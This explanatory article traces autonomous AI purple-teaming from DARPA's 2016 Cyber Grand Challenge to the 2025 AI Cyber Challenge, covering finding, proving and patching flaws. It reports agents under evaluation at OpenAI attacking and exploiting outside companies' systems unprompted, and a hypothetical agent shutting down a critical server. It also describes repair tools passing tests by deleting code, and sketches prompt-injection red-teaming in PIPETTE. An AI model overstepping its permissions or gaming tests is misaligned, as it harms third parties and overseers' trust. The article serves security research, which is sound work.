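# Autonomous purple-teaming with AI: attack, exploitation, patching and verification in one loop

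## Red, blue and purple teams, and what an automated loop does

Purple-teaming is security work in which attackers and defenders cooperate. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, a blue team detects the attacks and fixes the weaknesses that allowed them, and the red team attacks again to test the fixes. In autonomous purple-teaming, software does both jobs. Since about 2024, that software has usually included AI agents, which are language models that plan a task, carry it out with tools and read the results as they go. Earlier systems did some of this work without language models.

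The red team emulates a potential adversary and shows the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, according to *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. A neutral white team referees. An early name for the attackers was "tiger team", according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), and red teaming spread through US government agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both sides now have standard vocabularies. *From Promise to Peril* (2025) describes red team work in terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and blue team work in terms of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which organises defenders' controls.

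### Why the teams began to work together

A red team traditionally works in secret, because that is the only way to learn whether the defenders would notice a real intruder. But this means the defenders learn little until they receive a report. Dale (2019), in *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, argued that this adversarial relationship was out of date and that the two teams should share their work.

Few practitioners want to abolish the secret phase. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees a framework for attack tests on financial firms, and its *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires at least twelve weeks of secret, active red teaming, then a joint exercise no more than ten weeks after the red teaming ends. In one form of that exercise, the red team repeats its attack step by step while the blue team reports what its own systems registered. The systems may have registered nothing,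 recorded a log entry that nobody read, or raised an alert that somebody misjudged. EU law makes tests of this kind compulsory for some firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for which ones.

Practitioners disagree a little about whether purple is a team. Miessler, a security writer, calls it a function that improves the flow of information between red and blue, and thinks an organisation with a dedicated purple team probably needs to fix its red and blue teams. GitLab, a software company, treats purple teaming as an operation in which several security departments plan, attack, detect and respond together.

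### Where the handoffs lose time

*The Purple Team*, from the attack-simulation software vendor SCYTHE, lists the usual handoffs. The red team sends the blue team a report on its campaign. The blue team searches its logs for matching traces, writes and carries out a repair plan, and notifies the red team, which repeats the campaign under the same conditions. This can take many rounds.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an account of one such test, carried out on a large federal organisation in 2023. Its red team worked in secret for about five months, then spent three months with the defenders, whose response times measurably improved. Early in the test, the red team told its contacts about an unpatched server, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install the available patch. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the network while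 the security operations centre, the group that watches for attacks, knew nothing about it. The centre also could not change detection rules quickly, because several IT teams each controlled part of the tooling.

None of these delays came from finding a flaw or writing a fix. A machine that did both in an hour would not have shortened them unless it also had the authority to install patches and change rules.

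Vendors offer to remove the handoffs. Picus Security, which sells attack simulation, argues in a contributed article for The Hacker News (2026) that the detection tools work and that teams lose hours to unread messages, emailed PDFs and tickets awaiting approval. It proposes "autonomous purple teaming", a chain of agents that turns red-team findings into blue-team tests and blue-team gaps into the next red-team exercise. Low-risk fixes go out automatically, moderate-risk ones become tickets and a person reviews the rest. The name is largely a vendors' term. Schulman (2025), who runs the vendor Lasso Security, uses it in *The next innovation in AI for defense* for a different product, which attacks AI applications and adjusts the filters around them. Schulman promises to cut repair time from days to minutes but offers no measurement.

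The Picus article also makes claims about attackers' speed that deserve some suspicion. It puts the mean time from the publication of a vulnerability to a working exploit at 56 days in 2024, 23 days in 2025 and about 10 hours so far in 2026. It also contrasts a 73-second attack with a defender who needs at least 24 hours, but gives no measurement method for either figure. Public records show no such acceleration. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in this field, examined CVE records, the public catalogue entries for known vulnerabilities. The median time from a record to the first public exploit code was one or two days between 2020 and 2025, and five days in 2026. For flaws that attackers used, the median time from the record to a listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022.

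Part of the disagreement may come from how the delays are calculated. A few old flaws exploited years later can raise a mean considerably, and if Picus groups flaws by year of publication, those from early 2026 cannot yet have long delays. Lbath and colleagues counted only records with at least 104 days of follow-up. Still, Anthropic has shown a model writing exploits from published fixes within hours, so the vendors' claims may prove true later.

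### The stages of the loop

Researchers mostly describe the same cycle under other names. Contest organisers speak of cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *RvB* (2026) describes "red-blue games", in which a red agent writes a report with steps for reproducing its attack. A blue agent then uses the report and the source code to locate the fault, writes a patch and checks that nothing else broke. If the first repair fails, the blue agent gets up to three more tries.

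Lbath and colleagues separate four tasks with checkable results: discovering a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. A complete loop must also diagnose the vulnerability before patching it, then deploy the patch and retest.

| Stage | Input | Output | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discover | A codebase, program or running service | A suspected weakness and its location | The maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer confirms that it is real |
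| Prove | The suspected weakness | A verdict, with a proof of vulnerability if the flaw is real | Real flaws pass and false ones do not |
| Diagnose | The proof and the code | The root cause | The explanation accounts for the failure and for other routes to the same fault |
| Patch | The vulnerability, its proof and the diagnosis | A fix | The fix removes the root cause without breaking the software |
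| Verify | A candidate fix | A verdict | Correct fixes pass; wrong ones fail, even if they satisfy the tests |
| Deploy and retest | An accepted fix | Repaired software on the machines that need it | The old proof no longer works on the installed version, and the service still runs |

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. Many tools look for possible vulnerabilities by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs until one makes it fail. A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that, when run, shows the flaw is real. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to produce a security effect. Defenders can often repair the flaw using only the proof.

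Root cause analysis is the search for the fault in the code or design. Human exercises include this stage too, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) gives it its own section in the defenders' report. A poor diagnosis usually leads to a plausible patch, one that builds, stops the known proof of vulnerability and passes the available tests. A correct patch removes the root cause and leaves the software working. Patch validation distinguishes correct patches from merely plausible ones. People also get this wrong. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

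Deployment has no check comparable to the others, so Lbath and colleagues leave it out of their ratings. If the finder does not own the software, the fix has to go through the maintainer, the person responsible for the project, who can refuse it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the maintainer a set time, commonly 90 days, before publishing details. The patch gap is the time between the fix's release and its arrival on the machines that need it. In companies, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of those machines.

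### One flaw, followed through its records

A hypothetical program opens picture files, each containing a caption preceded by a number that gives the caption's length. The program sets aside room for 200 characters, then copies as many as the number specifies without checking whether it exceeds 200.

The discovery record lists the program's version and the line that copies the caption, and notes that the copy may run past the space available. This could be a false alarm, since an earlier part of the program might limit how much is copied.

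To settle that, the loop opens a test picture with an overlong caption while a memory checker watches. The program writes outside its allocated memory, and the checker halts it. The proof record holds the test picture, the exact build and the checker's log, so anyone can repeat the run.

The log shows the copying routine because the program stopped there. The diagnosis places the fault earlier, where the program reads the length and accepts any value. It also lists a thumbnail routine that uses the same length. Without that detail, the next stage would probably go wrong. A patch that checks the length only inside the copying routine would build, stop the proof and pass every existing test, but leave the thumbnail routine exposed. A patch that refuses all pictures with captions would also stop the proof.

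A good patch record therefore contains a comparison at the point where the program reads the number, plus a new test. The verification record holds the results of the build, the old tests and the proof. It also holds the results of checks that the proof does not cover, such as captions of exactly 200 and 201 characters, ordinary captioned pictures and the thumbnail routine. If the patch fails on thumbnails, the case goes back to diagnosis with the reason for the failure attached.

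The deployment record lists the release, the machines, the version on each and the result of rerunning the proof there. If one server still has an old copy of the picture reader inside another product, the flaw stays open there, even if the source code has been correct for a week.

### Source code, network defences and AI models

The picture reader is an example of repairing source code, where checks are strongest. The proof either works or fails, and a correct patch removes the flaw for everyone who installs it.

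On a running network, the repair is often a new detection rule, a firewall setting or a narrower permission, and the flaw may be in a product that the defenders cannot rewrite. They retest by repeating the red team's step and checking whether an alert fires or a control blocks it. A rule that matches one attack tool will pass this retest but miss a different tool, which is why CISA's team proposed rules that match behaviour. A bad repair can also do immediate harm. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and governance, describes a hypothetical agent that shuts down an old server to contain an attack, unaware that the server is handling $10 million of transactions an hour and has no backup. ISACA would let agents isolate test machines on their own but require a person's approval for production systems.

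An AI model has no faulty line of code to correct, so one way to repair it is to train it to resist attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. A red model learns to produce injections, and the researchers train the target model to resist the ones that succeed. Retesting measures how often attacks still succeed, so repair is a matter of degree. *PIPETTE* also examines whether a stronger attacker uncovers more weaknesses and so yields a more robust model, as this workflow assumes, and how much usefulness the model loses through the training. Another way to repair a model's safeguards is to place filters around it, as Schulman's product does.

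### Scales for autonomy and correctness

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of arrangements. Lbath and colleagues borrow the idea of levels from driving automation and rate each task by the work left to a person. (Scoring a whole loop is a separate problem, which researchers took up in 2025.)

- A0: the system contributes nothing. A maintainer who checks every incoming report by hand is working at this level.
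- A1: the system advises and a person performs every action. Lbath and colleagues put a code-repair model published by de Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues in 2024 here.
- A2: the system performs steps that a person specifies. In Google's pipeline of early 2024, a language model wrote the small programs that feed generated inputs to code during fuzzing.
- A3: the system plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck. Google's Big Sleep, which found previously unknown flaws in real software in 2024, belongs to this first generation of agents.
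- A4: the system completes the task on a given target without human intervention. By October 2025 Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects.
- A5: the system chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures. The example is an accident. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned on outside companies' systems without human direction and found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in them.

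A system keeps its level even if a person checks the results afterwards. No patching system has reached A5. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found a similar imbalance across security agents. Attack agents tend to run by themselves in sandboxes, while defence agents are considerably more likely to keep a human checkpoint. The checkpoint may reflect caution as much as a lack of ability, since a wrong response can disrupt a live service.

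The correctness scale measures the share of delivered results that hold up. At C0 most do not, and the autonomy level is then disregarded. Only about 5% of the reports that the curl project received in 2025 were valid, which would be C0 if they had all come from one system. At C1 most results hold up, but each still needs checking. In mid-2025, companies judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the XBOW agent to be genuine. At C2 results hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where no expert rate has been published. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which rolled back 0.53% of its fixes, is rated C2. C3 requires the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached C3 in May 2026, when independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings.

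This measures precision, so a system that reports three definite flaws and misses a hundred can still rate C2. Rollbacks are also a weak test of a patch, because people roll back an incomplete fix only if they notice that it's incomplete.

The ratings involve judgement. AI agents did the initial scoring, and when two of the researchers scored 16 combinations of task and access level for themselves, they agreed with the agents on 10. They then wrote down their rules and had the agents rescore everything. The researchers agreed with 15 of 16 new scores, though this time they were reviewing the agents' answers. Patch validation has the weakest evidence, mostly developers' reports about their own systems. Excluding results that lack checkable details lowers the rating for publicly available agents that verify patches from A4 to A3.

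## 2014 to 2023: the first machines that attacked and repaired software

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the first contest in which machines had to find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. It announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013 and held the final in August 2016. DARPA wanted to speed up repairs. According to the programme's web page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, experts still wrote each patch by hand, which could take months and left defenders at a disadvantage.

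More than 100 teams registered and seven reached the final. In the qualifying round, each machine had 24 hours to patch 131 unfamiliar programs and prove that the originals were vulnerable. DARPA (2016) reported that the final lasted almost ten hours. The seven machines attacked one another's copies of the same programs while defending their own, and an air gap prevented their developers from intervening.

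The programs arrived as compiled binaries, without source code. They ran on DECREE, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes as a purpose-built operating system. DECREE offered programs only seven basic operations, while Linux offers hundreds, so the machines had far less to model. It also made success easy to judge, because a machine could prove a flaw either by crashing a rival's program in a controlled way, which stood in for taking over a computer, or by reading four bytes from a secret area of memory, which stood in for stealing data.

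### What a patch cost

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organisers could not score security alone. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the formula they chose. In every round, each program earned its defender:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for passing functional tests and one for performance. The security score was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. The evaluation score started at 1 and rose to 2 if the machine's attacks on that program worked against all six rivals.

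The performance score depended on the patch's largest increase in processor time, elapsed time, memory use or file size, with file size counting a quarter as much as the others. The first 5% carried no penalty, but beyond that the score fell steeply. Installing a patch also took the program out of service for one round, during which rivals could download the patched version and look for flaws in it.

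The table applies the formula to a machine whose own attacks reach nobody, so that evaluation stays at 1.

| What happens in the round | Availability | Security | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original program runs and nobody breaks in | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The original program runs and a rival breaks in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The machine installs a patch | 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| A patched program runs at full speed and holds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
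| A patched program holds but loses half its availability | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

A team therefore lost two points if it patched a program that nobody was going to attack. If a rival was already exploiting the program, the team lost one point during the changeover and gained one in each later round. A patch that stopped every attack but halved availability scored no better than leaving the vulnerability unpatched.

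Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 programs, so Price and colleagues conclude that a machine would have done best to wait for a successful attack before patching. Several machines didn't wait, and one replaced all but three of its programs, apparently regardless of whether anyone had attacked them. It also withdrew some good patches because an unrelated program was using so much processor time that everything else looked slow. Another machine kept a patch in place after feedback showed that it had no availability, because the developers had removed the code for handling that case at the last minute.

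This strategy makes sense only within the contest, because a bank that waited for a successful theft before patching would lose money rather than a point. In the qualifying round, the organisers had run their own attacks against every patch, and an unpatched program scored zero. They dropped this test for the final because they expected their attacks to stop working once the machines began replacing programs, so the final produced rather little evidence about how good the patches were.

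The organisers also hoped that the performance penalty would push teams towards repairing the specific fault, since general-purpose defences usually slow a program down. But the test programs were so small that one extra page of memory could wipe out the availability score, so the organisers padded each program with an embedded PDF and a pointless calculation over it. Teams could remove the padding and use the freed memory and computing time for general-purpose defences, so many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

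### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, won the Cyber Grand Challenge. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), written by the company's chief executive, describes a system that combined several methods for each task and measured which one worked.

Mayhem looked for flaws by running fuzzing alongside symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for values that would take the program down a chosen path. Fuzzing is fast but tends to get stuck at conditions that random inputs rarely satisfy. Symbolic execution is slow but can get past those conditions. Mayhem passed work between the two. Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution for 33%, but Brumley notes that the fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution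 had already reached a promising part of the code.

Mayhem began repairing a program before it had found any bugs. It generated regression tests from the original program's behaviour, then rewrote the binary with general protections that make many kinds of attack harder. When it found a specific bug, it added a safety check at that point in the code. It replayed the tests on each patched version and measured the slowdown, then decided whether to install any of them. If the best patch added 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the vulnerable original unless there were signs that someone was attacking it.

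Mayhem covered nearly every stage of the loop, including deployment, but its diagnosis was limited. It only had to find where the program went wrong and which check would stop that, which it could do without any account of what the programmer had intended. Its regression tests had the same limit because they recorded what the original program did, whether or not it was correct.

Mayhem won the $2 million prize even though it was inoperable for about half of the 96 rounds, according to Defense One (2016). The scoring probably helped, because a machine that did nothing still earned two points for every program that nobody attacked. The runner-up, Xandra, came first in security and second in availability but only fourth in proving flaws, according to Nguyen-Tuong (2018) in *Xandra*.

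### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, against 14 of the best human teams in the world. The organiser, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), had adapted the contest to the machines' format. Patches still carried a penalty, rivals could download them, and efficiency affected the score.

Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winner, Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555. Brumley adds that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

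The result is hard to interpret because the conditions both hurt and helped the machine. The contest gave teams recordings of network traffic, from which they could learn how others were attacking them. In ForAllSecure's podcast episode *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, people from both teams recall that the recordings had the sender and receiver swapped. Human players noticed and switched them back, but Mayhem could not use the data until one of its developers spent much of a night correcting the error. The rules allowed this help, so the final score partly reflects human work. DEF CON also used about a dozen hard programs, whereas the machine contest had used around 100, mostly of easy or medium difficulty.

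Mayhem did have some successes. George Hotz, a well-known hacker on the winning team, had found a bug that looked very tedious to exploit. He was still working on it when Mayhem used the same bug to attack his team. Human teams also copied Mayhem's patches. Copying from other human teams was riskier because they sometimes hid back doors in their patches. The winning team, which included some of Mayhem's developers, knew that Mayhem would not do this.

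Another team used its own machine from the earlier contest to assist its human players, and came tenth. Alex Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, pointed out that you cannot tell from such a result how much was due to the skill of the people and how much to the system. The same problem affects later comparisons between automated loops and human teams.

After the contest, the developers put parts of these systems to commercial use. Brumley set aside Mayhem's offensive side because he thought defence mattered more, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. The security firm Trail of Bits turned its entry, Cyberdyne, into a bug finder for code audits. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes the work needed to make it handle real applications.

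### Replaying known attacks on running networks

In the same years, security teams automated a different part of purple-teaming on live networks, called adversary emulation. It reproduces the behaviour of a known group of attackers to test whether the defenders would notice. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, released a system for this called Caldera in 2017.

A Caldera operator installs a small program on the machines under test and chooses a profile, which is a list of techniques from the catalogue. The system carries out these techniques and can use what one step finds, such as the name of another computer, in a later step. At the end, the operator compares Caldera's timed record of every action with what the defenders' tools logged or blocked.

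Commercial products for breach and attack simulation, including those from Picus and SCYTHE, do much the same on a schedule. They run harmless versions of known attacks against a company's email filters, firewalls and monitoring, then report which ones got through. Their main benefit is that they can run again after every change to the network, while a human red team might visit once a year. Frequent runs can reveal a detection rule that has recently stopped working.

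These tools did not look for unknown flaws, and they mostly left repair to people. A product might suggest a detection rule, but an engineer had to decide whether it was safe to install. Caldera later gained an add-on for automatic responses, such as stopping a suspicious process, which limits an attack without removing the weakness behind it. Caldera could move through a company's network, and the contest machine Mayhem could repair a program it had never seen, but neither could do both.

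### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Software engineers were working on repair separately, usually for ordinary bugs and with access to source code. The best-known system was GenProg. It takes a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and finds the code that runs during the failure. It then makes random edits there, either deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. It keeps the versions that pass the most tests and combines their edits until one version passes them all. A 2012 paper reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs, for $8 each.

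In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked 414 patches generated by GenProg. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests that GenProg had used to accept them. Only five patches were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 bugs. Two related systems did about as badly: one correctly patched 2 of 24 bugs, and the other 3 of 105.

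Many of the wrong patches passed because the tests checked very little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit and ignored the image it produced. The test script for the programming language PHP was written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

Even the plausible patches were mostly useless. Of the 110 from GenProg, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program. For a bug in gzip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, the tests included a case that gzip handled wrongly, but none that checked whether the affected feature worked on ordinary files. The generated patches disabled the feature, so the failing test passed but gzip could no longer decompress ordinary files.

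Deleting code could also create a security hole. In libtiff, a faulty integer overflow check was rejecting valid input. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability from 2006 that let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It produced plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three systems it imitated. Qi and colleagues also repaired GenProg's test scripts, added tests that exposed its wrong patches and ran it again. After they added another round of tests, GenProg produced no patches.

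The figure of 105 is a slightly unfair basis for judging the tools, since 36 of those "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the software did and needed no repair. Excluding them would still leave a very low success rate.

Smith, Barr and colleagues found the same problem with a cleaner experiment in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a university programming course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, so a repair tool could use one set while the researchers kept the other hidden. The median GenProg patch passed every test GenProg had used and 75% of the hidden ones. If a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

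One of the programs returns the middle value of three numbers. A student's version failed one of the instructor's seven tests. GenProg repaired it using the other set of six tests, and the result passed all six. But the repaired program returned the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Given 6, 2 and 8, it returned 8 instead of 6. Only one of GenProg's six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the right answer. The repaired program failed two of the instructor's tests, one more than before.

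The students' own fixes also failed hidden tests, and the difference between their fixes and the tools' was not statistically significant. The students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the result is weak evidence of how professional developers would compare with the tools on large programs.

### Reading code and checking what it means

More tests would have caught these patches, but GenProg's rerun suggests that they would not have produced better ones. GenProg could only delete or rearrange statements already in the program. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 human changes to open-source projects in which existing lines of code could supply only 3 to 17% of the changes. Developers write new code using variable names, comments, documentation and their experience of similar programs, almost none of which the tools of 2015 used.

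Some repair tools did better by using more than the tests. Prophet, which learned the features of successful human patches from a large collection of open-source changes, correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs used to test GenProg. ClearView watched a program during normal use, learned conditions that usually held, and enforced them when an attack broke one. A red team tested it with attacks on ten Firefox vulnerabilities. ClearView stopped nine, with at least four correct patches, and the browser still displayed all 57 harmless pages that the red team chose as a check.

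Nobody had a general way to check that a patched program still did what its owner wanted. The Cyber Grand Challenge avoided the problem by having the people who wrote each program supply a generator for thousands of functional tests, which few real projects have. Ned, a member of both the Mayhem team and the winning human team, explained in the podcast that people also had to tell the machine which signs indicated a bug. A crash is easy to recognise, but nothing crashes when a website shows one customer another customer's invoices. To detect that bug, the machine would need to know who is allowed to see what.

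Language models could at least read the code and comments in which programmers express such intentions, and DARPA built its next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, around these models. Tests are still a weak check on repairs, as they were with the older tools. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) returned to this problem a decade later and measured how often language models' repairs pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones.

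## 2023 to 2025: how the AI Cyber Challenge systems found, proved and patched flaws

DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. In the final in summer 2025, the seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had hidden flaws, and tried to prove and patch what they found.

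Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the final, and two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third. University groups entered three more systems under the names Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug. The seventh finalist, Lacrosse, had updated a system that was almost ten years old.

The fullest account of these systems is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who read all seven codebases, analysed the contest database and questioned every team. Some of the researchers had competed for Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain or Lacrosse, and others worked for the company that ran the contest, so they were not independent of it. But they relied on the submitted code wherever it conflicted with a team's recollection, and at least two experts reviewed each codebase.

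### Real programs and no human access

The Cyber Grand Challenge used small programs written for the contest, but the AI Cyber Challenge used 24 real projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java, and supplied their source code. The projects ranged from an image library with 16,000 lines of code to Wireshark, a network analysis tool with 4.9 million.

The organisers used these projects to make 48 scored tasks containing 63 inserted flaws. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. Systems could also score by finding flaws that the organisers had not inserted.

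In 16 tasks, the system had to search a whole codebase, as a developer might before a release. In the other 32, it received a proposed change to the code and earned credit only for flaws that the change introduced or exposed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in old code that becomes reachable when a configuration setting changes.

Each task came with one or more harnesses, the small programs that fuzzing needs to pass input to part of the software. A flaw counted only if an input to a harness caused a crash or set off a sanitizer, a checking tool like the memory checker in the picture-reader example. Sanitizers can detect some flaws that would not normally crash a program, such as one that lets an attacker run commands. Requiring a crash or a sanitizer report made proofs easy to judge, but it excluded flaws that cause neither.

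Every team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. If a system overspent either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards counted. The systems could reach the approved models, the contest server and whatever they needed to build the software, but not the rest of the internet.

The organisers withdrew the teams' access when the round opened. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, points out that any single failure could therefore stop a system for good. To avoid patching the harnesses, Team Atlanta's system skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team found in a test that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, so the system would not have patched anything in them. The team fixed the rule in time, and later found that the projects in the final did not use that name.

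### What each submission was worth

Systems could submit proofs, patches, bundles and verdicts on alerts. An alert was a report from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, and the system had to judge whether the alert was right. A bundle linked submissions about the same flaw, such as a proof and the patch that stopped it.

| Submission | Points if correct |
| --- | --- |
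| Proof of vulnerability | 2 at the start of the task, falling to 1 at the deadline |
| Patch | 6, falling to 3 |
| Verdict on an alert | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle | Up to 7, with a deduction if any link is wrong |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers chose these weights to reflect how much of a developer's time a submission would save or waste. A patch offers a solution to a problem that a proof only shows to exist. A correct bundle spares the developer working out which reports belong together.

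The points for a proof or patch fell steadily over time:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

Timing for an alert started when the organisers sent it. A bundle earned half the combined points of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for correctly linking them to an alert. Zhang and colleagues give the range for a bundle as −7 to 7. Under DARPA's formula, however, a wrong bundle loses the alert bonus before its score is made negative, which would limit the deduction to 4.

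DARPA then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. A team lowered its r by submitting proofs that did not work, patches that fixed nothing, wrong verdicts, or extra patches for a flaw it had already fixed.

Suppose a task lasts 12 hours. A system submits a proof after three hours, when the time factor is 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. After six hours, when the time factor is 0.75, it submits a correct patch and earns 4.5 points. Bundling the two adds half their sum, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The next table shows what happens if the system also submits patches that fix nothing.

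| Useless patches | Accurate share (r) | Accuracy factor | Score for the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 9.38 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 9.34 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 8.79 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.802 | 7.52 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.590 | 5.54 |

The penalty starts small. A system could be wrong half the time and lose only 6% of its points, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of valuing developers' time. A maintainer who had to read three useless patches for each good one would probably want a harsher penalty than the formula imposes.

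### How DARPA judged a patch

To score, a patch had to build, pass the functional tests and stop every known proof of at least one flaw, including proofs from all seven teams and the organisers. In the picture-reader example, a patch that protected only the copying routine would fail if a rival had found the route through the thumbnails, but it could still score if nobody had.

This restored some of the contest between attackers and defenders to a format where nobody attacked a running system. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison of the seven teams, explains that the company's own system, Buttercup, looked for proofs that might break rivals' patches and submitted them. The tactic carried little risk because a working duplicate proof did not lower the accuracy factor.

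DARPA also banned several ways of hiding a flaw. A patch could not alter the harness or the tests, or help the program avoid the sanitizer. It also could not fix a "double free", an error in which a program releases the same memory twice, by removing every instruction that releases memory. GenProg had passed its tests with similar deletions.

Patches that built but failed the functional tests scored nothing, yet they did not count as inaccurate. DARPA chose this rule because developers routinely revise a patch after seeing test results, and because in some tasks the systems had no standard way to run the tests. Reviewers could also audit submissions after the round.

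The AI Cyber Challenge dropped two penalties from the Cyber Grand Challenge. Teams lost no points when a patch slowed the software, and they had no downtime from installing patches because the patches were never installed. The contest tested the loop from discovery to verification but not deployment.

### Two ways to find a flaw

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. Most also used language models to help the fuzzers or to search for flaws directly.

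A fuzzer works best with good starting inputs. Five teams collected some from public fuzzing projects before the contest, and six had language models create new ones, usually by writing short programs that generated them. Four systems also used a model when the fuzzers stopped reaching new code. The model read the condition blocking the fuzzer and tried to produce an input that satisfied it. Mayhem had used symbolic execution for this job in 2016. Among the finalists, only Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, still combined a form of symbolic execution with fuzzing.

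The other route began with the code. A model, often working with static analysers, listed places that looked vulnerable and filtered out probable false alarms. Theori's system, RoboDuck, could start from thousands of candidates and filtered them using the model's token probabilities as a measure of confidence. Shellphish and Lacrosse combined votes from several models or tools.

Next, an agent tried to produce an input that would prove the flaw. It might have access to the route through the code, the program's logs and the state of the running program. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system split this work between one agent that tried to reach the suspect code and another that tried to trigger the fault there. Buttercup had no separate stage for listing candidate flaws and left the agent producing the proof to identify them. Lacrosse listed candidates but used fuzzing rather than a model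 to prove them. 42-b3yond-6ug also relied on fuzzing for proofs.

These methods suit different flaws. An unexpected length or value is often enough to trigger a memory error in C, and a fuzzer can find one quickly. But a fuzzer's random changes rarely produce a valid PDF with an embedded form, or text that becomes dangerous only after the program decodes it. A model can read the code that checks the format and write an input to match.

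Five systems passed the models' output to the fuzzers, including failed attempts to trigger a flaw. An input with the right format but the wrong length didn't prove anything, but a fuzzer might need to make only a few small changes for it to work. In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system, the fuzzers also sent the models information about which code they had reached, and could pass back inputs that reached the suspect line without causing a failure.

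Teams relied on different methods to produce proofs. Theori describes a complete process that uses neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution, although its system, RoboDuck, also ran fuzzers. Fuzzing Brain seems to have relied most on models. Trail of Bits estimated that about 90% of Fuzzing Brain's proofs came directly from model reasoning, with thousands of agents working at once to compensate for their unreliability. That estimate came from an interview with the Fuzzing Brain team, before anyone outside the team had seen the code.

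All seven systems submitted new proofs as soon as they had them, since waiting cost points and duplicates were harmless.

### The repair cycle

The systems repaired flaws in much the same way. They generated a patch and validated it, and if it failed, they used the failure to produce another. Once a patch passed, they checked whether it duplicated one they already had, then submitted it.

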